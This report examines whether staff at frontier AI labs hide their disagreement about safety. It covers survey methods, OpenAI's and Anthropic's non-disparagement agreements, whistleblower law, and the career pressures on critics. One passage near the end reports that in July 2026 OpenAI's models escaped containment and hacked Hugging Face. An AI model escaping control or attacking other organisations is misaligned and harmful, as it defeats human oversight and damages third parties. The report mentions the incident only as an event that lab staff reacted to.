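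### Lying or believing in Shanghai

Jiang and Yang's *Lying or Believing?* (2016) found evidence of preference falsification without a list experiment. On 25 September 2006, Chinese television announced that Chen Liangyu, the popular Communist Party chief of Shanghai, had lost his post and was under investigation for corruption. Most foreign media described a power struggle instead. A national survey that other researchers had designed for other purposes happened to be under way, and its interviewers spoke to 119 people in Shanghai before the news and 281 after.

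Jiang and Yang chose three questions with an obviously loyal answer, such as whether following the government can never be wrong. They chose three others less obviously connected to the purge: how happy people were, whether the courts always agree with the government on major cases, and which group had benefited most over the past decade. Someone who believed the corruption charges should have become happier and more likely to name government officials as the main beneficiaries. Someone who thought the charges were a pretext should have become less happy and more cynical about the courts, but had no new reason to think officials were corrupt.

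They then compared the changes in Shanghai with those elsewhere in China. Scores on the three loyalty questions rose by 14 to 32% of a standard deviation, although one increase was not statistically significant. Happiness fell by 51% of a standard deviation and belief in the courts' independence by 42%. The number of people naming officials as the main beneficiaries barely changed. Shanghai's residents professed more support for the government, but their less guarded answers suggested they felt less.

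Jiang and Yang found that, after the purge, people who scored unexpectedly low on the indirect questions tended to score unexpectedly high on the loyalty questions. They found no clear link before it. Residents also professed more loyalty to older interviewers, whom they could more easily mistake for officials, again only after the purge. Both patterns count against the possibility that some residents sincerely became more loyal while others sincerely became unhappier. Residents also did not grow more optimistic about their own finances or want the state to run more industries, as they might have if they missed Chen but admired a leadership strong enough to remove him.

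The conclusion still depends on inferring private opinion from indirect answers, and on only 119 interviews conducted before the news. But these checks make sincere loyalty a much less likely explanation for the increase.

The gap between professed and actual support grew most among the wealthy, people with a college education, daily internet users and public employees. Jiang and Yang argue that people falsify most when they have information that contradicts the official account and a lot to lose by saying so. Private-sector employees lost even more faith in the government than public employees, but they did not profess more loyalty. Lab researchers resemble the public employees because they are well informed and depend on the institution they would be criticising. That makes falsification at labs plausible, though dissent is far riskier for citizens of an authoritarian state than for researchers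 who might lose their jobs.

The same method could work at a lab. If a staff survey had been running when OpenAI fired three employees on 1 October 2026, researchers could have compared answers from before and after the firings. They could have asked staff directly whether they trusted the leadership on safety, and measured trust indirectly by asking whether they expected to be working there in two years. If more staff had said they trusted the leadership but fewer had expected to stay, that would have suggested falsification. This design would miss any disagreement that staff were already hiding before the firings.

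### Honest answers and wrong guesses in Saudi Arabia

People can also answer a survey truthfully and still misjudge each other's views, a pattern called pluralistic ignorance. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the other 29. In the anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men could then earn money by guessing how many others in their session had agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low.

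The experimenters told a random half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who had not heard the true number, 23% chose the app. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had, and the increase came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group, and about 6% had had an interview, compared with 1%. The sample was too small to show whether more of them were working.

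Bursztyn and colleagues also used a list experiment to check whether men were giving the answer they thought was expected. In a national sample of about 1,500 men, 82% supported women working when asked directly, and the list experiment estimated 80%. The men were not hiding opposition when surveyed, yet 92% underestimated how many others agreed with them. A list experiment at a lab could likewise show that staff answer surveys honestly, but they might still stay silent because they misjudge their colleagues' views.

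Such misjudgements are probably smaller among people who discuss the subject more. Saudi men who often discussed it with friends and relatives judged other men's views fairly accurately, while those who rarely did were far off. Lab researchers talk about AI risk all the time, so we might expect smaller errors among them. But they may discuss the size of the risk much more freely than whether their own company should stop. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, suggests that the exact question matters. It largely reproduced the original underestimate, but found a markedly different pattern for questions about how a woman's job affects her family.

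### What surveys of safety researchers have found

In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, asked about 125 alignment researchers for their own views and for their guesses about the community's. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported that more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought the community did. They also tended to see progress in AI capabilities and in alignment as compatible, and wrongly expected others to disagree. They were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising, so the errors were confined to certain questions.

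These answers are now out of date, especially those about timelines. The sample was also self-selected, since the researchers responded to posts on two online forums. One reader who had abandoned the survey suspected it mainly attracted junior people with time to spare. Berg and colleagues replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year.

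The larger problem in applying the results to labs is that they combine researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with people at universities, nonprofits and training programmes. The combined figure therefore can't show whether most lab staff wanted a slowdown in 2024. If they had the same views as the rest of the field, most of them privately did, and hidden disagreement may have been widespread. But if people who wanted a slowdown were much less likely to work at labs, most lab staff may have opposed one.

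Surveys that record employers may get few answers from the labs. In a 2021 survey of safety researchers, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, nobody gave DeepMind as their employer. One commenter on the results recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in an earlier survey they believed was anonymous, because the answers might make them or the community look weird. They answered honestly anyway. People can evidently worry about their reputation even in an anonymous survey, and the worry need not involve an employer.

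AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what stops people from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they can use. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI includes trivia that only insiders should know, to catch impostors. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results. People with complaints may be overrepresented among the respondents.

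In interviews described in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, many current and former insiders said employees did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Such distrust makes any disagreement less likely to reach management, though distrusting a reporting system is different from disagreeing with the company's strategy.

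Asking employees can also be risky. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing policies, but the questions go to companies rather than employees. The answers can show that a policy exists, but not whether staff would dare to use it.

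*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity, both pressures that a threshold model would predict. The 82% is the most striking recent figure, but it is one of the least useful for detecting hidden disagreement, because "AI workers" is a much broader category than safety researchers at frontier labs. The question also covers even a single minor concern, so someone who once kept quiet about an inaccurate chatbot would count among the 82% even if they fully supported their company's strategy.

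### A list experiment for the labs

Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on frontier-lab staff. One difficulty is the small number of people to survey. In the example with 200 researchers, if individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 15% or 65%. Cutting the margin to 10 points would take more than 1,500 respondents, but Glass.ai found only 373 full-time safety staff at four labs.

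A better design would need fewer people. The ordinary statements could include pairs that people rarely accept together, such as one favouring more remote work and one favouring more days in the office. Most people's counts would then be close to the average, making the effect of the sensitive statement easier to see. The counts must still vary a little, because if everyone agreed with exactly two ordinary statements, an answer of "3" would reveal that the person also agreed with the sensitive one. Each researcher could also receive two different lists, with the sensitive statement added to one of them at random, so that everyone contributes to both sides of the comparison. If the ordinary counts had a standard deviation of 0.5 and answers to the two lists were unrelated, 200 respondents would give a margin of error of about 12 points.

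The sensitive statement should concern the strategy the labs share, such as "My company should stop training more powerful models even if its competitors continue". A statement about the size of the risk would be less useful because staff can already voice that worry fairly safely. After the lists, everyone would say directly whether they agree with the sensitive statement and guess what share of their colleagues do. If the lists showed much more agreement than the direct answers, staff would be hiding their views even from an anonymous survey. If the guesses were too low, staff would be misjudging each other's views. If the lists, direct answers and guesses all showed little agreement, most of the silence would probably reflect real support for the company, and the next step would be to survey people who had turned down jobs there.

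The labs could send the invitations so that the survey reaches more than just discontented staff. A university that receives no funding from the labs could hold the data and publish only combined results. Staff would answer on their own devices. The survey would still miss the views of people too nervous to open the link, so the university should publish the response rate alongside the estimate.

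## Non-disparagement agreements and the price of criticism

Under a non-disparagement agreement, a current or former employee promises not to criticise the company. For several years, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign one. A non-disclosure agreement covers only confidential information, so someone who has signed only that can still call the company reckless, as long as the argument relies on public information.

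### OpenAI's exit agreement

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both resigned. Leike's first statement was only "I resigned", and several days passed before he explained that he thought the company had drifted away from a culture of safety. Other former employees were saying almost nothing. On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported a reason for this silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She had seen OpenAI's agreement for departing employees, which forbade them to criticise the company for life or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

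*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post that appeared soon afterwards, quotes the wording. Signers promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. They also promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever" and accepted liability for all damages a breach might cause the company. A derogatory statement can be true, so on a strict reading even accurate criticism could have left a signer owing more money than they had.

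On 22 May Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, that described how OpenAI got departing employees to sign. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. After one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped warning him that it could cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. He would have kept his stake but might not have been able to sell it for years, if ever.

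OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. The promise not to criticise the company was older. One person who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit and employees had no equity, signed a version without the equity provision.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, quit in 2024. He wrote that he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. He did not sign the non-disparagement agreement. When forum user simeon_c suggested that funders should compensate him, Kokotajlo replied that the equity he gave up would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this meant giving up about $85 for every $15 the family had left.

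He wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he had no particular accusation in mind and was not sure what he would want to say. He was also a bit scared of media attention. The confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined would continue even if he refused, so the price he expected to pay would secure only his right to give his opinion.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign also made the arrangement easier to expose, because anyone who had signed would break the agreement by confirming that it existed. He publicly confirmed that leaving without signing meant giving up the equity, and Piper cited him.

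### The reversal

In response to Piper's first report, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. On 18 May Sam Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised, and wrote that he had not known about it and should have.

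The documents Vox published four days later made it harder to accept that Altman had not known about the terms. In April 2023 he had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested stake to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and choose who could take part in tender offers. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how these clauses had got in without his knowledge. The dispute continued into April 2025, when twelve former employees asked a court to hear their views on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of them accused Altman in a declaration of lying to staff about what he had known.

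In a memo to former employees on 23 May 2024, quoted by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. The wording covered Kokotajlo. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the people released as a majority of past employees. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had still not committed to letting its critics sell their shares on the same terms as everyone else.

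Some people who had been released still hesitated to mention their release. One of them noticed that the release email lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so announcing the release would have been a breach. This person asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission to discuss it, and the department agreed. Others received broader emails in which the company wrote that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all.

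### Anthropic's severance agreements

Around the start of July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied for the company in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He added that the company had come to think this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June.

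Severance agreements, which offer extra pay in return for signing, usually go to people who are dismissed or laid off, so someone who resigned from Anthropic might never have seen the clause. One employee who left in June 2023 reported that nobody had offered it to him. Turning down the offer meant losing a payment the person had not yet earned, while refusing OpenAI's terms meant risking most of what they had already earned.

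McCandlish said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this. Habryka objected that the ones he knew of clearly forbade any mention of the clause. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, had signed one of these. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement, only that everyone who had signed one could now talk about it.

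Anthropic promised not to enforce existing agreements against people who raised safety concerns, though it would continue to honour mutual ones. Nanda asked whether it would still enforce the existing agreements against criticism on other subjects. Anthropic later released him from his entire agreement, but he noted that its position on other people remained unclear. One commenter asked why Anthropic had waited for Habryka to reveal the practice instead of disclosing it in May, when the OpenAI story broke.

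### How secrecy changes what silence means

In the threshold formula, the cost of speaking, *k*(1 − *r*), shrinks as more colleagues speak. A contractual penalty need not shrink in the same way, because a company can withhold shares from its fiftieth critic as easily as from its first. If the penalty is *c*, a researcher who values honesty at *e* speaks when

*e* ≥ *k*(1 − *r*) + *c*, or *r* ≥ 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*k*

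With *e* at 4 and *k* at 10, a penalty of 1 raises her threshold from 60% to 70%. If the penalty is more than 4, she stays silent even when everyone else is speaking, and outsiders can't distinguish her from someone with no objection. The penalty may be less rigid in practice. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the agreement, thought it would have looked extremely bad for the company to enforce it, and suing dozens of people would have looked worse.

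OpenAI's clause applied only to people who were leaving. Many current employees did not know it existed, so it could affect them only through what they saw others do. In the earlier team of ten, six people were willing to criticise the training run only because two colleagues had done so first. If those two resign and sign the agreement, the researcher who would speak only after 20% of the group had spoken sees nobody do so, and the rest stay silent too. The people most willing to object are probably also among the most likely to resign, so an exit agreement tends to silence the people who would start a cascade.

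Keeping non-disparagement agreements secret then misleads outsiders. Imagine that 100 people have left a lab, 50 of them have serious criticisms, and 40 of those critics would speak if everyone were free to. The 60 silent people would include 10 critics, so an outsider could reasonably put the chance that any silent person is a critic at one in six. But if all 100 have secretly signed agreements, nobody speaks, and the outsider may conclude that hardly any of the lab's former staff are critics, even though half of them are.

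Once the contract becomes public, the outsider learns that the silence was no evidence either way and returns to their earlier estimate, perhaps one in two. Nobody has criticised the lab yet, and the clause still binds all 100 people, but the news may also change what a researcher inside the lab expects. If she thought she was alone in her doubts because 100 former colleagues seemed content, she now has reason to think that others share them. In Kuran's model, a change in expectations can be enough to start a cascade.

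People can also overcorrect and assume that every quiet former employee has signed an agreement. The canaries post listed prominent people in AI policy and safety testing who might still be bound by OpenAI's agreement, but three had to be removed after reporting that they had never signed. The post borrowed an idea from companies that publish a notice saying they have received no secret government demands for data, then take it down if one arrives. Former OpenAI staff who were free to speak would say so publicly, which would make the others' silence stronger evidence that they were still bound. More than 500 people might have signed, and only five had publicly reported their release.

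Piper replied in the comments that the writers were reading too much into this. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release had all since told her they were free, as had many others. The overwhelming majority of the email's recipients had simply not commented in public.

### The four demands of "Right to Warn"

In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some of them anonymously. They asked the companies to accept four principles.

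| Demand | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No agreements that bar criticism over risks, and no use of vested equity to punish it | Largely met at OpenAI and Anthropic, which dropped their standard clauses, though mutual agreements remain |
| A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Partly met. Large developers must now have an anonymous internal channel under California law, but it need not lead to an independent organisation |
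| A culture of open criticism, with freedom to raise risks in public as long as trade secrets stay protected | Uneven. Some staff criticise their employers openly, but this depends on the company's tolerance |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No lab appears to have accepted this in full |

OpenAI had already begun to meet the first demand when the letter came out, so that change was not entirely due to the letter. Anthropic's record on the second shows how hard it is to make an internal channel independent. By July 2024 the company had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Reports went by default to the officer in charge of the policy, then McCandlish. Employees who did not trust him could go to the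 board through its contact, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister.

The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then publish confidential information. But without it, someone who has seen an alarming test result may be allowed to say they are worried but not to explain why.

### What the law protects

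California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing employees for reporting serious dangers, or using contracts to stop them from reporting. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

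There is still no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to the summary on congress.wiki, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill would also protect reports about some lawful conduct, because its definition of a violation includes failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. In July 2026, PolicySoup's page on the bill still listed it as in committee, with no further activity.

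The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people, including former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and agreements cannot waive its protection. Since August 2026 it has expressly applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also protects some public disclosures, such as those made when a regulator has not acted on a report in time or when the public is in imminent danger. But it only covers reports of breaches of EU law, which include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. It is uncertain how much the directive helps an employee in San Francisco.

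The researcher who thinks a training run should wait six months has seen no single test result that proves a specific danger, but she thinks the chance of disaster is too high to go ahead. The run is legal, and the company has followed its published safety policy. A report to California's attorney general might be protected if she could show a specific and substantial danger, but a general belief that the race is reckless probably wouldn't qualify. If she posted the same belief online, SB 53 would not protect her. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't prohibit.

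Lawmakers have a reason to leave this gap. A law protecting every public disagreement would stop a company from removing a manager who campaigned against the plans she was supposed to carry out. Legal protection works best where a court can check the facts, such as whether a company skipped a required test. Disagreement over whether to race rests mostly on forecasts, which courts are badly placed to judge.

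### Why companies want confidentiality

Labs have ordinary reasons to keep secrets. A rival could copy an unpublished training method, and a description of a security weakness could help someone steal a model. Secrecy can also serve safety directly, as when a lab withholds the details of a test in which a model gave useful help with a biological weapon. Staff may also speak more frankly in meetings if they don't expect to read their words in the press.

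Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who had signed at least three non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, defended them in the discussion that simeon_c began. He argued that they were standard practice and did not stop people from discussing information they had obtained in other ways. He considered non-disparagement agreements much worse, and thought that signing a secret one should disqualify a person from any role in which others might take their silence about a company as approval. Another participant answered that non-disclosure agreements have a similar effect in practice, because people who are unsure what they can legally say tend to share almost nothing about the company.

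Companies can also make a case for non-disparagement agreements. If a company dismisses someone for good reason and they complain in public, it may be unable to reply without exposing private information about other staff or inviting a lawsuit. Paying the person not to discuss the dismissal can suit both sides. But that doesn't require a lifelong ban on criticism or a duty to hide the ban. A much narrower contract could cover only the dismissal, let the person say they were paid not to discuss it, and leave them free to criticise the company's later conduct.

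### How much silence contracts explain

Most people made no statement after OpenAI released them from the agreements, which did not surprise Piper. If the contracts had been the main barrier to criticism, it should have surged. Some criticism did follow, including the twelve former employees' court filing in 2025. Twelve is about 2% of the 500 or more people who may have signed the agreements, but the filing concerned OpenAI's nonprofit structure, and many people with other complaints would have had no reason to join it. Hilton thought that most former staff did not want to disparage OpenAI anyway, or to attach their names to a controversy. He also mentioned some lingering legal doubt and said that people might be taking their time.

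Safety staff also kept leaving. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that a group of about 30 people working on the risks of artificial general intelligence had shrunk to about 16 within months. He described those leaving as "individually giving up", which suggests that removing the clause had not turned private frustration into collective protest. But some had left before the clause was removed, and the estimate comes from a single former colleague.

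People who had never signed also rarely criticised the labs in public in those years. OpenAI's current employees had not yet reached the exit agreement, and many Anthropic employees who resigned would never have received a severance offer. Many in both groups may have had little to criticise. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that when the board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of staff threatened to quit unless he came back. Platformer infers that most of them preferred a conventional, commercial start-up to the cautious laboratory the board had in mind. The threat is strong evidence against a large hidden majority of opponents, but it is not conclusive, because a colleague who refused to join would have stood out and everyone's equity was worth more if Altman returned.

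The contracts could still have mattered more than these comparisons suggest. If they silenced the few people who would have spoken first, they also affected colleagues who never signed anything but might have joined in. Ending the clause in 2024 was too late for criticism that someone might have voiced in 2021, when a different group of people was deciding whether to speak.

One person who signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and later worked at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever influencing their decisions. They had assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They said it had probably still had some effect, because they wanted labs to see them as someone who kept promises and could be trusted with confidential information.

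This person nevertheless believed that many researchers, themselves included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of labs beyond a small circle. They put confidentiality agreements first among the causes, since most of what an insider knows is confidential. They also cited a wish to be seen as a neutral expert rather than an advocate, and the labs' informal power. A lab that disliked what someone said could become less keen to collaborate with them, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly, or make life harder for their friends who still worked there.

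## Career, influence and loyalty where employers share one strategy

A lab can make a critic's career harder without invoking any contract. The harm depends on who else would hire her. A competitor may be glad to have her if she objects to something only her own lab does, such as selling advertising. But if she objects to racing, most companies that could offer her similar work are racing too.

### The same criticism in two job markets

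In the threshold formula, *k* is what a researcher loses by criticising alone. Suppose the researcher who wants the training run to wait six months is certain to lose her job if she says so. She would lose unvested shares worth 4 units to her. She would also lose the chance to work on frontier models, worth another 10, but only if all four other labs turned her down. She values honesty (*e*) at 4.

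| | Other labs reject her employer's strategy | Other labs share it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one lab turns her down | 56% | 88% |
| Chance that all four do | About 10% | About 60% |
| Cost of criticising alone (*k*) | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Threshold (1 − *e*/*k*) | 20% | 60% |

Her threshold triples, although her objection and her job have not changed. In the earlier team of ten, where *k* was 10, only two people spoke before the alarming test result. If *k* were 5 for everyone, seven would speak without waiting for anybody, and an eighth would join them.

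In the table, the labs decide independently. If they all reason alike, so that either all four would hire her or none would, her chance of losing frontier work is 88%, which raises *k* to 12.8 and her threshold to 69%. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often labs turn away each other's critics.

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. He accused both labs of gambling with people's lives, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. He may have changed employers for unrelated reasons, but moving to a third lab could hardly have resolved that objection.

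Government officials can face a similar lack of alternatives. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) drew on his years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House. He thought American officials were reluctant to resign in protest partly because, unlike ministers in some other countries, they had no parliamentary backbench to retreat to.

A shared strategy can also make dissent less risky at several companies at once. When Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within days, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a slowdown. Researchers at four labs could now quote their own bosses when asking for a joint slowdown. Asking one lab to stop while the others continued was probably as risky as before.

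### What a critic can lose without a contract

Labs usually pay partly in shares that vest over several years, and someone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. As of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to go public within a year. A public offering would let staff sell shares far more easily, so being fired in the months before it would be especially expensive. The prospect of an offering may only delay criticism, since a researcher has less to lose once she has sold her shares. The most sought-after researchers already have some protection, since their perks include favourable vesting schedules, according to Curi.

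Leaving also means losing access to unreleased models and large amounts of computing power. Neel Nanda, the former Anthropic employee who later led a team at Google DeepMind, described the advantages of working inside a lab in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. His colleagues could work directly with Google's Gemini models and knew which tests the company's decision-makers cared about, including some that weren't public. An outsider with a good safety technique would first have to convince a team like his that it was worth their time.

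Dissent can also be socially difficult, because a researcher who says that her lab is endangering everyone is also telling her friends that their work is dangerous. Nanda said he found that keeping a very different view from the people around him was hard and took active effort. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times (in a report reprinted by The Irish Times) that people had long been very scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme.

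Friendship can also give employees a private way to voice dissent. When Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Members of that chat had evidently shared their views with each other while the public heard much less. The remark is good evidence of hidden dissent among them, but it does not show how many of their colleagues would have agreed.

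Loyalty to a lab may also rest on fear of its competitors. In a 2025 online discussion, an Anthropic employee called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" but defended his work on making models more capable. He thought it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, though he considered the resulting acceleration a downside. He said he would probably quit if a large share of staff at other labs felt as he did, but he did not believe they would act on the same reasoning.

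A researcher's threshold for quitting depends on people at other companies, whose private views are hard to see. If many of them are in the same position, each may be staying because they wrongly believe the others disagree with them, though that belief may also be correct. Even if they knew the others agreed, they would still have to worry about Chinese developers, and American labs fear that agreeing among themselves to pause could break competition law.

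### Staying quiet to keep influence

The Anthropic employee was responding to Bagiński and Buteau's *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, which argues that lab staff who would prefer a ban on dangerous AI to the current race should say so publicly. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind (apparently Nanda, since he cites his own 80,000 Hours interview) made the fullest case against doing so.

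He expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy people inside the lab and reduce his influence there. He thought he was already making the company safer through research and targeted persuasion. He suggested that someone who wanted to change a lab's culture would do better to circulate an internal memo or share alarming test results on popular internal channels.

He also described how companies control media appearances. A researcher who says something inflammatory on a podcast may not be allowed to do more, and the company's communications staff often require the right to edit the recording. He said only true things in interviews and avoided subjects on which he couldn't say anything worthwhile within those limits. In this report's terms, that is self-censorship rather than preference falsification. He acknowledged that listeners who thought he was speaking his whole mind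 might draw wrong conclusions, but he considered that a risk worth taking.

But he declined to call for a ban mainly because he thought it was politically unrealistic and that governments would probably implement it badly, rather than because he feared for his influence. He asked readers to consider that he might simply disagree with them before concluding that he was corrupt. The same person can stay silent on one subject to protect his influence and on another because he disagrees.

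His main opponent in the discussion, who had written a book in favour of a ban, thought this kind of caution misled governments, because politicians look to the labs for signs of danger and hear researchers talk cheerfully about technical progress. Several elected officials had told him they had noticed that labs never asked for all labs, including their own, to be shut down. He thought researchers should leave if their company would not let them mention in passing that they wished the race would stop, and that they should give that as the reason.

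The two also disagreed about numbers. The Google DeepMind researcher would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, had been willing to make such a statement. His opponent thought that even 12 respected people at one lab would widen the range of acceptable opinion there. The petition on pacing the frontier drew 1,000 or more signatures from lab staff, but it asked for much less than a shutdown, so it doesn't refute the forecast of 50. It does show that the number of people willing to speak can depend heavily on what they are asked to support.

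Waiting makes sense for a researcher who has a real say in a coming decision and would lose it by speaking publicly. Suppose speaking now would do 5 units of good, while staying quiet preserves a 10% chance of changing a later decision, which would do 100 units of good. Waiting is then worth 10 units. But this assumes that she will use her influence when the time comes. If there is only a 40% chance that she will, waiting is worth 4 units, and speaking now is better.

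Thomson saw many officials fail to use their influence, a problem he called the "effectiveness" trap. An official gives way on one issue to stay effective on later ones, and the same argument applies again when the later issue arrives. Even senior men with secure reputations kept quiet for fear of losing their connection with power. A researcher can partly protect herself by deciding in advance what would make her speak out and telling someone she trusts.

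Officials who did object could become harmless. George Ball, an under-secretary of state, voiced doubts about the Vietnam War, and his colleagues made him the official devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, felt they had given the case against escalation a full hearing, and then escalated the war. Thomson admits that things might have got worse faster without Ball. Thomson also recalls that the White House used private doubters to placate the war's critics. He himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and tried unsuccessfully to have a question mark added to the title.

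Labs could domesticate dissent in the same way. The Anthropic employee said he regularly expressed his views internally and had not found that it hurt him socially, although he doubted this was true elsewhere. Such tolerance is welcome, but it might also mean that nobody expects his objections to change anything. A list of decisions the company changed after staff objected would help show whether such objections have any effect.

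Waiting can also be sensible for each researcher but bad for the group. If ten researchers each had a 3% chance of changing a decision through quiet advice and a 2% chance by objecting publicly alone, each would do better to advise quietly. The chance that at least one of them succeeded would be about 26% if their chances were independent. A public objection from all ten might have a 50% chance, but no researcher could bring one about by speaking alone.

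Saving influence also doesn't reduce the penalty for speaking later. If all ten researchers wait for a crisis, nobody is speaking when it arrives, and the first critic still faces the full penalty *k*. By then, each of them has also spent years watching nine colleagues who seemed content.

The Anthropic employee was about 70% confident that a moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement, but he did not campaign for one in 2025. He wanted to prepare for a push after "warning shots" or a rise in public support. A warning shot came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss it, and many agreed that the industry was moving too fast. Some staff signed a letter that summer, but the individual warnings that The Irish Times quotes from people still at the labs came after Coxon's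 resignation in September. These employees may have needed someone to go first as well as a crisis, though his resignation also gave them a news story to respond to.

One solution is for employees to agree on when they would speak out. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that same week to help employees jointly hold their companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who remained at the labs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". An organised group can decide beforehand which broken commitment would lead its members to speak publicly, which worried individuals can't do separately.

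### Jobs outside the labs

Employers outside the labs limit how much a critic can lose. If the labs share a strategy and METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, offers the researcher a job worth half as much to her as frontier work, her *k* falls from 10 to 7 and her threshold from 60% to 43%. But an outside employer can help only if it is able to hire people the labs dislike.

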